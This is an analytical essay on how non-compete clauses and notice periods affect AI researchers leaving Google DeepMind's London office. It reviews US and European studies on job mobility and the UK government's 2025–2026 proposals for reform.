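DeepMind had also moved most of the scientists behind AlphaFold to other work, including Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which summarises a Financial Times report from July 2026. Some transferred to Isomorphic Labs. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific research, said the lab no longer organised teams around single grand challenges.

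The break-up is not clear evidence of a crisis. DeepMind told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose work helped lay the foundations for AlphaFold, said she would have moved on too, since the team had achieved its goal.

John Jumper and Jonas Adler had also been given important work. Earlier in 2026 they joined Code Strike, a team Google set up to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Google therefore had more reason to enforce a non-compete against them than if they had still been working on protein structure prediction, where DeepMind has shared much of its work.

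Estimates of how many AlphaFold scientists have left vary widely. The Financial Times reported that nearly a quarter of the original papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left, while Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors (45%) had. They may have counted different groups. Zeki may also have counted transfers to Isomorphic Labs as departures, although those people still work for Alphabet. Google would have no reason to enforce a non-compete against someone it had transferred itself, so counting these moves would make it seem easier than it is for a DeepMind researcher to leave for Anthropic.

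### Why the data need to separate London from California

None of Zeki's published figures on departures separates London from California, so the totals alone cannot show whether the disputed non-competes, which affect mainly London staff, reduce departures. Suppose DeepMind has 1,000 researchers in London and 2,000 in California, and without any restrictions 10% of each group would leave in a year, for a total of 300. If non-competes halved the London rate, 250 people would leave, 50 from London and 200 from California. But 250 would also leave if the non-competes had no effect and higher pay reduced the rate to about 8.3% in both places.

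DeepMind's overall ratio of arrivals to departures could also fall sharply if Californian staff began leaving for Meta and OpenAI in large numbers, even if every London researcher stayed.

Separate departure figures for each office would help, but they would not isolate the effect of the contracts. London researchers might leave less often because fewer AI companies have offices nearby, or more often because they feel that California is taking over. As with waiting times, an analyst would also need to compare people who left for rivals with people who left for universities.

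Zeki could also look for delays by repeating its analysis in the autumn of 2027 and separating the London and California offices. If moves to rivals rose sharply from London six or twelve months after the resignations of June 2026, but not from California, that would suggest that the contracts had delayed people. If the London researchers never appeared at rivals, it would be more likely that the contracts had deterred or redirected them, although some might have stayed for other reasons.

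## What studies of non-compete law find about job moves and innovation

Outsiders cannot directly measure the effect of DeepMind's contracts without separate departure figures for London. But economists have studied the effects of non-competes in the United States, where the rules differ by state and sometimes change.

It is not enough to compare people who have a non-compete with people who don't, because employers choose whom to ask. A company may save the clauses for staff whom rivals most want, and those people might change jobs often anyway. Comparing California with Massachusetts runs into similar trouble, since the two states differ in much more than employment law. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, events that change the law for some workers but not others, for reasons unconnected with how often those workers change jobs. They then calculate:

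(rate after − rate before, where the law changed) − (rate after − rate before, where it did not)

The subtraction removes the effects of anything that affected both groups, such as a national recession. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It still gives the wrong answer if something else happened in only one of the places at about the same time.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

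Michigan banned non-competes in 1905. In March 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, along with other old statutes, as part of a reform of the state's competition law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, read more than twenty pages of official analysis of the reform and found no mention of non-competes. Two lawyers who had practised in Michigan at the time told them that nobody had intended the change. One of them, Louis Rabaut, said, "We backed our way into it." An unintended repeal makes it easier to separate the effect of the law from other reasons people changed jobs, which would be hard if companies had lobbied for the repeal because they were losing staff.

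Marx and his co-authors used patents to track when inventors changed jobs. An American patent lists the inventors, their home towns and usually the company that owns it, so someone whose successive patents belong to different companies has probably changed jobs. The sample was 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform, in Michigan or in one of ten states that did not enforce non-competes. In a draft of the study, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change employers within the state, relative to inventors in the other states. The published version put the fall at 15.4%, according to *Locked In* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022).

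Job moves in Michigan fell only relative to those in other states, levelling off in the 1980s while moves elsewhere kept rising. California was one of the comparison states, so its technology boom may explain part of the gap, although the researchers adjusted for each patent's broad technical field. Patent records also omit any job in which a person invented nothing patentable.

The effect was larger for specialists. Inventors whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in a few technical areas became a further 12.4% less likely to move. Marx and colleagues contrast a C++ programmer, who can find work in almost any industry, with a speech recognition scientist, whose likely employers are mostly competitors. A researcher who trains large language models is much more like the speech recognition scientist.

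### Inventors who left the state

A Michigan inventor with a newly enforceable non-compete could also move to a state where courts would ignore it. This is the closest parallel to a move from London to California. *Regional disadvantage* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used the same accident to study such moves. The researchers built career histories for 540,780 inventors from patents, then matched Michigan inventors with similar ones in the ten states that still did not enforce non-competes, which left 23,351 patents for the main comparison. The table shows the share of patents that revealed a move to a new employer in a different, non-enforcing state. "Highly cited" and "many collaborators" mean above the median before 1985.

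| Inventors | Michigan, before | Michigan, after | Other states, before | Other states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| Highly cited | 0.27% | 0.31% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| Less cited | 0.20% | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Many collaborators | 0.21% | 0.51% | 0.29% | 0.20% |
| Fewer collaborators | 0.25% | 0.22% | 0.17% | 0.11% |

The rate of leaving rose by about a third in Michigan and fell by about a third elsewhere, so Michigan inventors' likelihood of leaving doubled relative to that of the others. Moves from Michigan to states that enforced non-competes fell, as one would expect if people were trying to escape the clauses. The researchers also ran checks where they expected no effect, and they found no clear effect when they substituted Ohio for Michigan, looked at transfers within the same company, or pretended that the reform had happened in 1984 or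 1986.

But these percentages are so small that the 23,351 patents contain only about 50 moves, with fewer in each subgroup. The raw rates show a doubling, while the relative increase is more than fourfold in the statistical model, which adjusts for differences between inventors. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Marx and colleagues conclude that Michigan was especially likely to lose its best inventors. For highly cited inventors, most of the evidence in the table comes from a sharp drop in departures from other states, mainly California and Connecticut. In Michigan itself, departures rose more among less cited inventors. But when the researchers excluded California and Connecticut, highly cited Michigan inventors did leave more often, while less cited ones did not. The result for inventors with many collaborators is more convincing, because their departure rate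 more than doubled in Michigan itself. They hear about more jobs and more employers know them, which is also true of well-connected AI researchers.

The researchers also met an engineer who had worked for an internet search company in New York. When a nearby competitor offered him a job, his old employer threatened legal action but never sued. The competitor moved the job to its California office, and he moved there to take it. Anthropic could do the same for a DeepMind researcher, who might need a visa, unlike the New York engineer.

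### Hawaii's ban for technology workers

Hawaii made the opposite change in July 2015, when it banned non-competes for employees of technology businesses. The law defined these as companies that earn most of their income from software or information technology. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared these workers with people in other Hawaiian industries and with technology workers in other states. They used official payroll records, which cover nearly everyone and do not depend on patents.

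Before Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers, about 9.1% of these workers left their employer in an average quarter. The ban raised this by about one percentage point, or 11%. Pay for new hires rose by 4.2%, and average pay for all technology workers rose by 0.7%.

The increase in departures was about 1.1 percentage points in the first year and then shrank to about 0.7. The data end in early 2017, so the increase may have shrunk further after that. They also cover all departures, including those of people who moved to another industry or stopped working.

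The timing of the extra departures is slightly odd because Hawaii's ban applied only to new contracts. Most people who left in the first months must have signed their contracts earlier, so their non-competes were still valid. They may have thought the ban covered them, or been more willing to move because their next employer could not bind them with a new non-compete. Hawaii banned non-solicitation clauses at the same time, so some of the extra departures may have come from former colleagues recruiting one another, which could matter a lot in AI.

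The same researchers followed careers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers who started in a state that did not enforce non-competes. People who started in stricter states were also more likely to move to another state while staying in the same industry, which fits the Michigan results.

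### Why unenforceable clauses still deter people

A non-compete can keep someone in a job even where no court would enforce it. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) analysed a survey of about 11,500 American workers. People with non-competes changed jobs less often, and those who did move were more likely to go to a non-competitor. This was true both in states that enforced the clauses and in states that did not.

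Non-competes were a factor in about 40% of decisions to refuse a competitor's offer, according to an earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018). State law did little to explain which workers saw their clause as an obstacle. Their beliefs about the law and reminders from their employer mattered more. Workers who were reminded of their clause were 39 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of the clause. But employers probably remind the people they most expect to lose to a competitor, so the reminders may not have caused the whole difference.

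In the same survey, about two-thirds of people who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision about changing jobs. Among those with more than a bachelor's degree, 40.7% said it had affected at least one such decision.

Prescott and Starr (2024) found in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable non-compete clauses are binding. In states that do not enforce non-competes, about 70% of employees wrongly believed the clauses were binding, according to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online law journal.

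Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, tested non-competes and reminders about them in a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem that employers choose who signs. A finance company made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters. Some contracts had no non-compete, some announced one on the first page, and others had one on page seven. Half the people who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on page seven. A competitor later offered the recruiters work. The non-competes had no detectable effect until the finance company sent people a reminder of their obligations. After that, people whose contracts announced the clause on the first page were 36% less likely to move to the competitor, and those with the clause on page seven were 52% less likely.

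The experiment also tested the usual legal justification for non-competes. Every contract included a confidentiality agreement, and recruiters without a non-compete were no more likely than those with one to pass the first company's secrets to the competitor. This is useful evidence against Lord Denning's argument that a duty of confidentiality is too weak to rely on. However, the recruiters had spent at most an hour screening CVs, so they knew far less than someone who has spent three years training Gemini. They could also protect the secrets by refusing to leak a document, but an AI researcher who leaks nothing may still be unable to forget which experiments failed.

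A DeepMind researcher with an offer from Anthropic can probably get good legal advice, so mistaken beliefs about the clause should matter less at that stage. They could matter more for colleagues who assume the clause is binding and never apply. In England, even a specialist lawyer often can't say for certain whether a particular clause is valid, which gives a cautious person another reason to obey it.

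### The Silicon Valley argument

In the 1990s AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, credited much of Silicon Valley's success to a culture in which engineers changed jobs often and shared what they knew. Route 128, the technology district around Boston, had a more closed culture and fell behind. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that Silicon Valley's culture came from California's ban on non-competes, which let engineers take their know-how to competitors. Each company lost some knowledge when people left but gained from the people it hired, and the region as a whole became more inventive. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so companies there could stop staff from taking ideas to competitors.

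California's ban on non-competes may plausibly have helped Silicon Valley grow, but it dates from the nineteenth century, long before there was a computer industry. North Dakota and Oklahoma have had similar bans for almost as long and have no equivalent of Silicon Valley. Michigan's car industry both boomed and declined while the state banned non-competes. At most, then, a ban helps a region that already has universities, investors and a growing industry.

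Later tests, including two described by Marx and colleagues, support parts of the argument. Stuart and Sorenson found in 2003 that when a biotechnology company was sold or listed on the stock market, more new biotechnology companies followed in places that did not enforce non-competes. In 2006 Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that, among the twenty largest metropolitan areas, computer workers changed employers within their region more often in those in California. The researchers warned that they had "no direct evidence" that the law was the reason, and that local culture could also explain it.

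Michigan again provides a cleaner test. After 1985 its technical workers became more likely to switch industries, and those who switched earned less, according to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016). They had apparently moved to fields where their skills were less useful. Fewer workers in the state moved into new types of job, so Michigan may have been slower to take up new technology. Rabaut told Marx and his colleagues that employers there grew less keen on non-competes over time. They liked the protection from poaching, but found that the clauses also stopped them from hiring.

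The best argument for non-competes is that a company will invest more in employees who cannot leave for a rival. PYMNTS's *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* reports a link between stricter enforcement and more spending on training and capital. Smith School of Business' *Should Non Compete Agreements Be Non Starters* presents the work of researchers who concluded that the clauses keep some people in jobs that suit them badly but encourage employers to train staff. The researchers warned that a complete ban might help in the short run but leave the workforce less skilled later.

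Newer studies of individual workers give this argument mixed support. *Do non-compete agreements help or hurt workers* (Gopal, Li and Rawling, 2025) used a survey that followed a group of Americans over many years. It found that pay rose by 10% when people signed a non-compete, though the advantage had halved six years later, and it found no increase in formal training. *The Impact of Non-Competes on Wages and Job Tenure* (Hobijn, Kurmann and Potter, 2026) used the same survey and found that signing was associated with faster wage growth for highly educated workers and slower growth for the less educated. Highly educated workers may get something in return for signing, such as better projects or access to confidential work, or their pay may have been about to rise anyway.

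There is less evidence that non-competes encourage research. Marx and colleagues cite a study of public companies in which enforcement was associated with lower spending on research and development. Anthropic and OpenAI spend heavily on AI research in California, where ordinary non-competes are unenforceable, so companies evidently don't need the clauses to make this kind of investment. Non-competes might still affect how openly a company shares results among its own staff. If Google could not delay departures, it might let fewer employees see its training data and failed experiments, which would slow its research.

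A move from DeepMind to Anthropic also spreads knowledge less widely than Gilson's account might suggest. Anthropic would learn from the researcher, but it also keeps much of its work secret, so universities and small British companies might learn little until the researcher moved again or founded a start-up.

### Britain, and countries where employers must pay

About 26% of workers in Britain believe they have a non-compete and another 23% are unsure, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (2026), the UK's competition regulator, in its response to the government's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*. The share is over 40% in information technology and in professional and scientific services. Non-competes appear at every income level and are most common among the highest earners. In the United States, Starr, Prescott and Bishara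 found in *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (2020) that about 18% of workers have one, though the surveys asked different questions.

The British figures measure what workers believe, and a quarter of the workforce doesn't know whether they have a non-compete. The figures also don't measure how many people the clauses keep in their jobs. Andrews, Garnero and Holttinen surveyed workers and companies in fifteen countries, including the UK, for a 2026 report for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Between a fifth and a third of private-sector employees had a non-compete, and 5% of all employees said that one had stopped them from changing jobs. If those 5% all had non-competes at the time of the survey, the clauses had kept between 15% and 25% of the people bound by them from changing jobs.

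Andrews and colleagues also found that productivity was 1.9% lower where non-competes were 10 percentage points more common in an industry. They suggest that fewer workers in these industries move to the most productive companies and that good ideas spread more slowly. They don't claim that the whole relationship is causal, since industries with weak productivity might use more non-competes for some other reason.

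American employers usually don't have to pay people during a non-compete, so the American studies are a poor guide to the effects of paid ones. France, Germany and Italy require payment. Since 2022, Finland has required employers to pay 40–60% of salary, depending on the length of the restriction, according to Kääriäinen, an employment lawyer there. Payment could reduce the effect of non-competes by leading employers to use fewer of them and by making the wait easier for employees to bear.

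The OECD's comparison of strict and permissive countries provides very little evidence about the effect of compulsory pay by itself. The same 10-point difference in how common the clauses are is associated with 1.5% lower productivity in countries that make non-competes harder to use, and 2% lower in permissive ones such as the UK. But these estimates are imprecise, and compulsory pay is only one of nine rules in the index that ranks the countries, accounting for 50 of the 700 possible points.

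Austria's 2006 ban on non-competes provides better evidence on a European ban, but it covered only workers below a pay threshold, unlike DeepMind's researchers. Young (2024), in *Noncompete Clauses, Job Mobility, and Job Quality*, found that the ban raised the share of affected workers who changed jobs each year by 0.3 percentage points, an increase of only 2%. Their overall earnings did not grow faster. The effect is far smaller than in Hawaii, perhaps because low-paid Austrians were less likely than software engineers to have offers from competitors. Finland's reform would be a better test, because it covers all non-competes and left them legal. Economists could compare job moves in Finland and a neighbouring country before and after the reform.

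### How much of this applies to DeepMind

The American data measure job moves, and a long wait between jobs can reduce that number even if nobody changes their mind about leaving. Michigan's 15.4% therefore doesn't show that the contracts deter 15.4% of DeepMind's would-be leavers. Suppose a researcher would otherwise move every four years. A six-month wait before each move would make that every four and a half years, or 11% fewer moves. A twelve-month wait would mean 20% fewer, so delay alone could produce an effect in London as large as the one in Michigan.

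In America, non-competes probably also deterred some moves. Balasubramanian and his colleagues found that technology workers kept each job about 6% longer in states with average enforcement. Long notice periods could also lengthen jobs, but American staff rarely serve them. Neither the patent records nor the Hawaiian payroll data show how long people waited between jobs, so the studies are better evidence that non-competes deter or redirect moves than that they delay them.

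DeepMind's clauses should be more effective because they involve few people. Google can easily notice who is leaving and remind them of their contract, and a researcher would struggle to hide a move to Anthropic. Many also have specialised skills that are worth most to direct competitors, and in Michigan, job moves fell most among specialists.

The Competition and Markets Authority expects non-competes to hold back high earners less than other workers, since high earners have more bargaining power and can better afford time without work. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of how AI skills spread between companies, cites evidence that executives who sign non-competes are only about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year. But English judges are more willing to enforce the clauses against senior staff, who may also have more to lose in shares.

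Google reportedly pays people while they wait, which should clearly make non-competes less of a deterrent to leaving. Someone with a mortgage and children can accept a six-month delay on full salary, but not without pay. Yet payment may also make people more likely to wait the full period. They have less reason to challenge the clause in court or start the new job early, and each monthly payment reminds them of the restriction.

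Non-competes should deter moves even less when the new employer is willing to wait. An ordinary worker in Michigan or Hawaii might lose an offer by asking to start six months later. Anthropic or OpenAI can wait for a scientist they badly want, which should mostly remove the scientist's fear of ending up without a job, although the restriction lasts just as long.

These differences suggest that DeepMind's contracts deter a smaller share of researchers from leaving than the American clauses did, but delay more of those who leave. The contracts probably deter junior staff more often, because fewer companies will wait for them.

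## Proposals to change UK law and what they would do to the waiting time

In May 2023 the UK's Conservative government said it would limit non-compete clauses to three months, half the six months that former DeepMind staff have described as common. It lost power in July 2024 without passing the limit into law. The plan came from a consultation that ministers opened in December 2020, hoping that making it easier to change jobs would help the economy recover from the pandemic. An official 2023 assessment, cited by the Competition and Markets Authority, estimated that non-competes were keeping up to 400,000 employees from joining a competitor or starting a competing business.

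In an earlier review, ministers consulted on non-compete clauses in 2016 and decided two years later to leave the law alone, according to the Employment Lawyers Association's *Reform of Non Compete Clauses in Employment Contracts* (2026). Most respondents said that restrictions on leavers were a valuable tool for employers and did not unfairly stop anyone from finding other work. The association counts the current proposals as the third attempt at reform in ten years.

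### Five options

The current attempt began on 26 November 2025, when the Labour government's Department for Business and Trade published a working paper. It estimated that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically of about six months, according to Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*. It also cited polling in which some clauses lasted as long as 24 months. The department asked for views by 18 February 2026 on five options:

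- a legal limit on how long a non-compete can last;
- a limit that varies with the size of the company;
- a ban on all non-competes in employment contracts;
- a ban that covers only people who earn less than a set salary;
- a ban below that salary, plus a three-month limit for people who earn more.

Only some of these proposals would affect AI researchers, though those could change their position greatly. A ban on non-competes for low earners, for example, could free many childcare workers without changing the contract of anyone on a Gemini team.

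### The replies

The Competition and Markets Authority supported the last option. It thought a time limit alone would do little for low earners, because they rarely get to negotiate the clause and can't afford even a short period without pay. Nearly half of British families have less than £1,500 in savings. In a 2022 government survey, 90% of the employees who knew about their non-compete before signing did not try to negotiate it.

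The authority preferred a limit to a ban for high earners, partly because they can better afford a gap between jobs and partly because it thought the arguments for non-competes, such as protecting research plans, were more likely to hold for their roles. The point about income applies less clearly to DeepMind researchers, who are reportedly paid while they wait and so mainly lose time. The authority did not explain why three months would be long enough to protect a company's secrets, or say whether a shorter limit would be enough.

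The Employment Lawyers Association, whose roughly 7,400 members act for both employers and employees, opposed general reform. It argued that the existing reasonableness test lets judges respond to the facts of each case, and that there is too little evidence that non-competes reduce job moves or innovation in Britain. It considered the foreign evidence mostly descriptive and of limited relevance. The criticism about relevance is fair, but "mostly descriptive" is too harsh a description of the American studies of Michigan and Hawaii, where a change in the law affected some workers and not others.

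The association accepted that the present system has faults. Some employers put the same non-compete in every contract, even though a judge would probably refuse to enforce it against junior staff, because they expect people to comply rather than pay for a court case. The association wanted the government to protect low-paid workers and make the court process fairer. It also wrote in February that it knew of no British industry pressing for change.

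TheCityUK, a lobby group for financial and professional firms, went further in *Our response to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) working paper* (2026), opposing both a ban and any general time limit. Its main argument, which English judges have relied on since the 1970s, is that a company can prove a breach of confidentiality only after the secret has been disclosed. It added that the right length for a non-compete depends on what a person knows, so a general limit would be wrong for many jobs, even if it varied with company size. The group was willing to discuss salary thresholds, including a tiered version in which non-competes would have a shorter maximum length for lower earners and no maximum for the highest earners. Under the tiered version, a well-paid AI researcher would be in the same position as today.

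TheCityUK also warned that a ban could drive jobs and research out of Britain, since New York, Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai all enforce reasonable non-competes. This is plausible for a hedge fund, but much less so for Google DeepMind, whose other main base is in California. Ordinary non-competes are void there, so moving a research team from London to Mountain View would not let Google enforce them.

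Employers are less united than their lobby groups suggest. The law firm Mishcon de Reya surveyed its employer clients and published the results in August in *Non-compete reform* (2026). The most common preference, at 41%, was to keep the current system, and 86% opposed a full ban. But 59% supported some kind of reform. Of all respondents, 24% preferred a simple time limit and 19% preferred a salary threshold with a time limit for higher earners. Both options would limit the clauses of highly paid staff, and their combined share of 43% was slightly larger than the share who wanted no change.

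These percentages warrant some caution because Mishcon de Reya describes the sample only as a cross-section of its employer clients and does not give its size, so 41% could be seven firms or two hundred. Clients of a London law firm are also not typical employers, and the survey did not include employees.

### A letter from DeepMind's alumni

On 29 September 2026, the industry that the Employment Lawyers Association had not heard from gave its view in an open letter called *Free to Start and Scale*, published by Inherent Labs, the AI start-up founded by former DeepMind staff. *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026) reports 22 signatories, including the chief executives of the voice company ElevenLabs and the video company Synthesia, and names several investment firms that backed them. Other coverage refers to "20 founders", which may leave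 out signatories who run companies they did not start.

The signatories asked ministers to ban lengthy restrictions on people who have already left a job, and to curb long notice periods and garden leave. They worried that if the government restricted only non-competes, companies would find other ways to hold on to staff.

They describe the lack of movement between jobs as "a classic collective action problem". A London start-up that dropped its non-competes would lose people sooner but could not hire any sooner, because recruits from other companies would still have to wait. If all companies dropped them together, each would lose people sooner but also hire sooner. No company wants to go first, so a law that applied to all of them might leave most better off.

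Google has much less reason than the founders to want a British ban on non-competes. Its researchers leave mainly for American companies, whose Californian staff can already join Google without waiting out a non-compete. A ban would therefore speed up departures from DeepMind's London office but few arrivals. Google might still gain some recruits from London trading firms, which employ similar people under long restrictions.

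Enterprise Britain, a campaign group set up by two entrepreneurs, supports the same cause. In its survey, 87% of the bosses of fast-growing companies named non-competes as a barrier to their hiring plans (Lyon, 2026, *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*). However, the survey figure does not show how many recruits these companies lost or how long they waited for the others.

### The promise of 9 October

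Ten days after the letter, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, promised a new law on non-competes at a conference in Manchester (official transcript: Burnham 2026, *PM speech at the Innovation Nation Summit*). As Ingham quotes him, he said companies had "gone too far" with non-competes and that the law would stop the clauses getting in the way of hiring by the most promising start-ups and growing companies. He also said the government would make sure workers in "the everyday economy" could change jobs, and would "bring forward options" on the wider use of restrictive practices.

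Many headlines went further than he did. Within hours, Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) reported a ban. But a three-month limit, or a law that helped only certain employers, could also count as removing a barrier to hiring. Lawyers were more careful. Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* describes a plan to restrict the clauses, and Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, wrote that the stated purpose was to keep them from being a "drag on innovation".

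Burnham's wording leaves open whether the law would help anyone who wants to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. James (2026), in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*, reported that it would deal with clauses that make it harder for start-ups to hire. If the government took that literally, it could release people only when they join or found a small, growing company. OpenAI and Anthropic would be hard to describe as promising British start-ups. A researcher could then leave DeepMind for Inherent Labs and start straight after their notice, while a colleague with the same contract who wanted to join OpenAI would have to wait. Such a narrow law might lead some researchers to choose British companies over American ones, which ministers would probably welcome.

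It is also uncertain whether the government will limit notice periods. Before the speech, Lyon reported that Burnham would act against notice periods of up to 18 months, which he described as common in finance and large technology companies. But in the passages that Ingham quotes, Burnham promised legislation on non-competes and only "options" on other practices. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, came closer to a commitment in a post on X, though he did not promise limits. According to Сизов, he wrote that alongside its work on non-competes the government would look at tackling other restrictions, such as long notice periods.

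Technology investors and lobbyists were pleased. Matt Miller, a founding partner of the investment firm Evantic Capital, thought the change would help make Britain a leader in AI, and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition expected it to have a significant effect on economic growth, though neither had seen a draft law.

Finance industry groups were much less happy. TheCityUK's members were "very disappointed", one of its managing directors told the Financial Times, and Jiří Król of the Alternative Investment Management Association accused the government of "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" to help technology companies. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses* reports both remarks and adds that some leading hedge funds keep portfolio managers out of the market for 18 months to two years. These funds have more to lose than Google, because a three-month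 limit would take three months off a typical DeepMind clause and at least fifteen off theirs.

This opposition could affect whether the law covers AI researchers. TheCityUK's chief executive, Miles Celic, said there should not be a "one size fits all" approach, and an obvious compromise would be to exempt finance or to cover only technology companies, as Hawaii did. Either version would cover DeepMind's contracts. But if the government satisfied finance by exempting all highly paid staff, most AI researchers would be exempt too.

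Ingham notes that the speech gave neither the scope of the law nor a timetable. In mid-October there was still no bill. Mishcon de Reya warned employers in August not to expect quick results. The previous government took 29 months to respond to its own consultation and then ran out of time.

### Nine months under each option

The table uses the earlier example of a researcher with three months' garden leave and a six-month non-compete, who waits nine months to join a competitor, or six if the garden leave is set off against the non-compete. These figures are invented because the length of DeepMind's notice periods is not public. The table assumes that any limit on the length of non-competes is three months and that the researcher earns more than any salary threshold.

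| Change in the law | Wait without set-off | Wait with set-off |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 months | 6 months |
| Three-month limit | 6 months | 3 or 6 months |
| Three-month limit for large companies only | 6 months | 3 or 6 months |
| Full ban | 3 months | 3 months |
| Ban below a salary threshold | 9 months | 6 months |
| Ban below the threshold, three-month limit above it | 6 months | 3 or 6 months |
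| Ban only for people joining start-ups | 9 months | 6 months |
| Full ban, after which Google requires nine months' notice | 9 months | 9 months |

A full ban would cut the wait the most, but a researcher in London would still have to serve three months' notice, whereas staff in California usually give little.

The salary threshold alone would not help this researcher. It could help some junior staff if the government set it high and counted only basic salary, because shares make up a good part of what AI researchers earn. Someone on £90,000 with another £60,000 a year in shares would be below a £100,000 threshold if only basic salary counted, but well above it if shares counted too.

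The limit that varies with company size would presumably be strictest for large employers, which Google is by any definition. But the government could also base the limit on the size of the hiring company, which would fit Burnham's remarks about start-ups. Anthropic's size would then matter as well as Google's.

With set-off, the effect of a three-month limit depends on whether it applies before or after garden leave is deducted from the non-compete. Let N be the notice period, G the garden leave, C the non-compete in the contract and L the legal limit, and take N = 3, G = 3, C = 6 and L = 3 months. If the limit applies first, the wait is N + max(0, min(C, L) − G) = 3 + 0 = 3 months. If the deduction comes first, the wait is N + min(L, max(0, C − G)) = 3 + 3 = 6 months, and the researcher gains nothing from the reform because set-off had already cut the non-compete to three months. Unclear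 drafting on this point could lead to years of legal dispute.

Parliament would also have to decide what happens to a clause that exceeds the limit. It could treat a six-month clause as a three-month one, or make it void. Voiding such clauses would cut the wait to three months in both columns, at least until Google issued new contracts, and would give employers a strong reason to stay within the limit. It would also fit current law better, because English judges already refuse to rewrite an excessive clause. But it would punish employers who wrote their contracts years before the limit existed.

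Senior researchers would gain more from a time limit. A researcher with a twelve-month non-compete and the same three months' notice now waits fifteen months if there is no set-off. A three-month limit would cut that to six months, saving nine months, compared with three for the colleague with a six-month clause. Google has the best reason to protect what senior researchers know, which is why TheCityUK wants no limit for them.

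How much protection Google would lose depends on how quickly its secrets go out of date. If they lose half their value every 3.6 months from the day the researcher goes on garden leave, the present nine-month wait keeps about 82% of their value from Anthropic. Six months under the limit would keep 69%, and three months under the ban would keep 44%, so the limit would reduce Google's protection fairly little and the ban rather more. If secrets instead take a year to lose half their value, the figures are 41%, 29% and 16%, and most of the value reaches Anthropic even with the present wait.

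### Longer notice as a substitute

The last row of the table shows what worried the founders. An employer that can no longer use a non-compete can instead write a longer notice period into the contract and send people home for all of it. In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) expects City firms to do this and writes that their lawyers were "10 steps ahead" of the government.

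In February, the Competition and Markets Authority recommended paid notice and garden leave as "more targeted" ways to protect a business. They are fairer in one respect, because the employer must keep paying. But they are not more targeted, because an employee on garden leave normally can't work for anybody, while a non-compete rules out only competitors. If Google replaced a six-month non-compete with six more months of notice, a researcher who wanted to become a professor would wait nine months instead of three, unless Google agreed to release them early.

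Someone whose contract currently has set-off could also end up worse off. They now wait six months, and six months' notice would be enough to replace that, but an employer drafting a new standard contract might well choose nine months for everyone.

The cost normally deters employers from replacing non-competes with longer notice periods. A company that does not pay for non-competes would go from three months' pay per leaver to nine. The change would be smaller for Google, which reportedly pays salaries throughout. For example, if a researcher earned £200,000 a year plus £300,000 a year in shares that vest only during employment, three months' notice and a six-month non-compete on salary alone would cost £225,000. Nine months' notice would cost £375,000. The extra £150,000 is a lot for one person, but Google might think it worth paying to keep a Gemini team leader away from Anthropic for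 six months longer than the ban was meant to allow.

After the exchange, the researcher would wait just as long, but their shares would keep vesting and Google would keep paying into their pension. However, they would owe Google an employee's full loyalty for all nine months, so they could not help their next employer in any way, even by recruiting a colleague.

Long notice also has a disadvantage for employers, because contracts often set the same period for both sides. A company that wanted to close a project would then have to give everyone on it nine months' notice, or pay them to leave sooner. A contract can require more notice from the employee than from the employer, but candidates with several offers might refuse to sign it, and the AI researchers most worth restricting are the most likely to have those offers.

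Employers could also use shares to get around a ban. The Employment Lawyers Association describes share plans and bonus schemes that contain their own non-competes, and others under which employees forfeit unvested shares if they join a competitor. Judges can be more lenient towards restrictions in commercial agreements than in employment contracts, so a non-compete in a share plan may last longer. A ban limited to "employment contracts", the phrase in the working paper's title, might not apply to these schemes. The prospect of losing £600,000 in unvested shares could keep a researcher at Google as effectively as a six-month non-compete, although Anthropic could offer to make up the loss.

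### Would a court hold someone to nine months' notice?

English judges do not order people to work for an employer, but they can forbid someone to work for a competitor during the notice period, provided the employer keeps paying them and has a legitimate interest to protect. Courts have already seen twelve-month notice periods in the trading cases. Damien Couture, the quantitative researcher at Jump Trading, spent a year on garden leave before the dispute over his non-compete reached a judge.

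Nine months would therefore not be unusual for a senior researcher with recent knowledge of an unreleased model. It would be harder to justify for someone two years out of university. Much as with a non-compete, a judge would ask what that person knew and how long the knowledge would stay useful.

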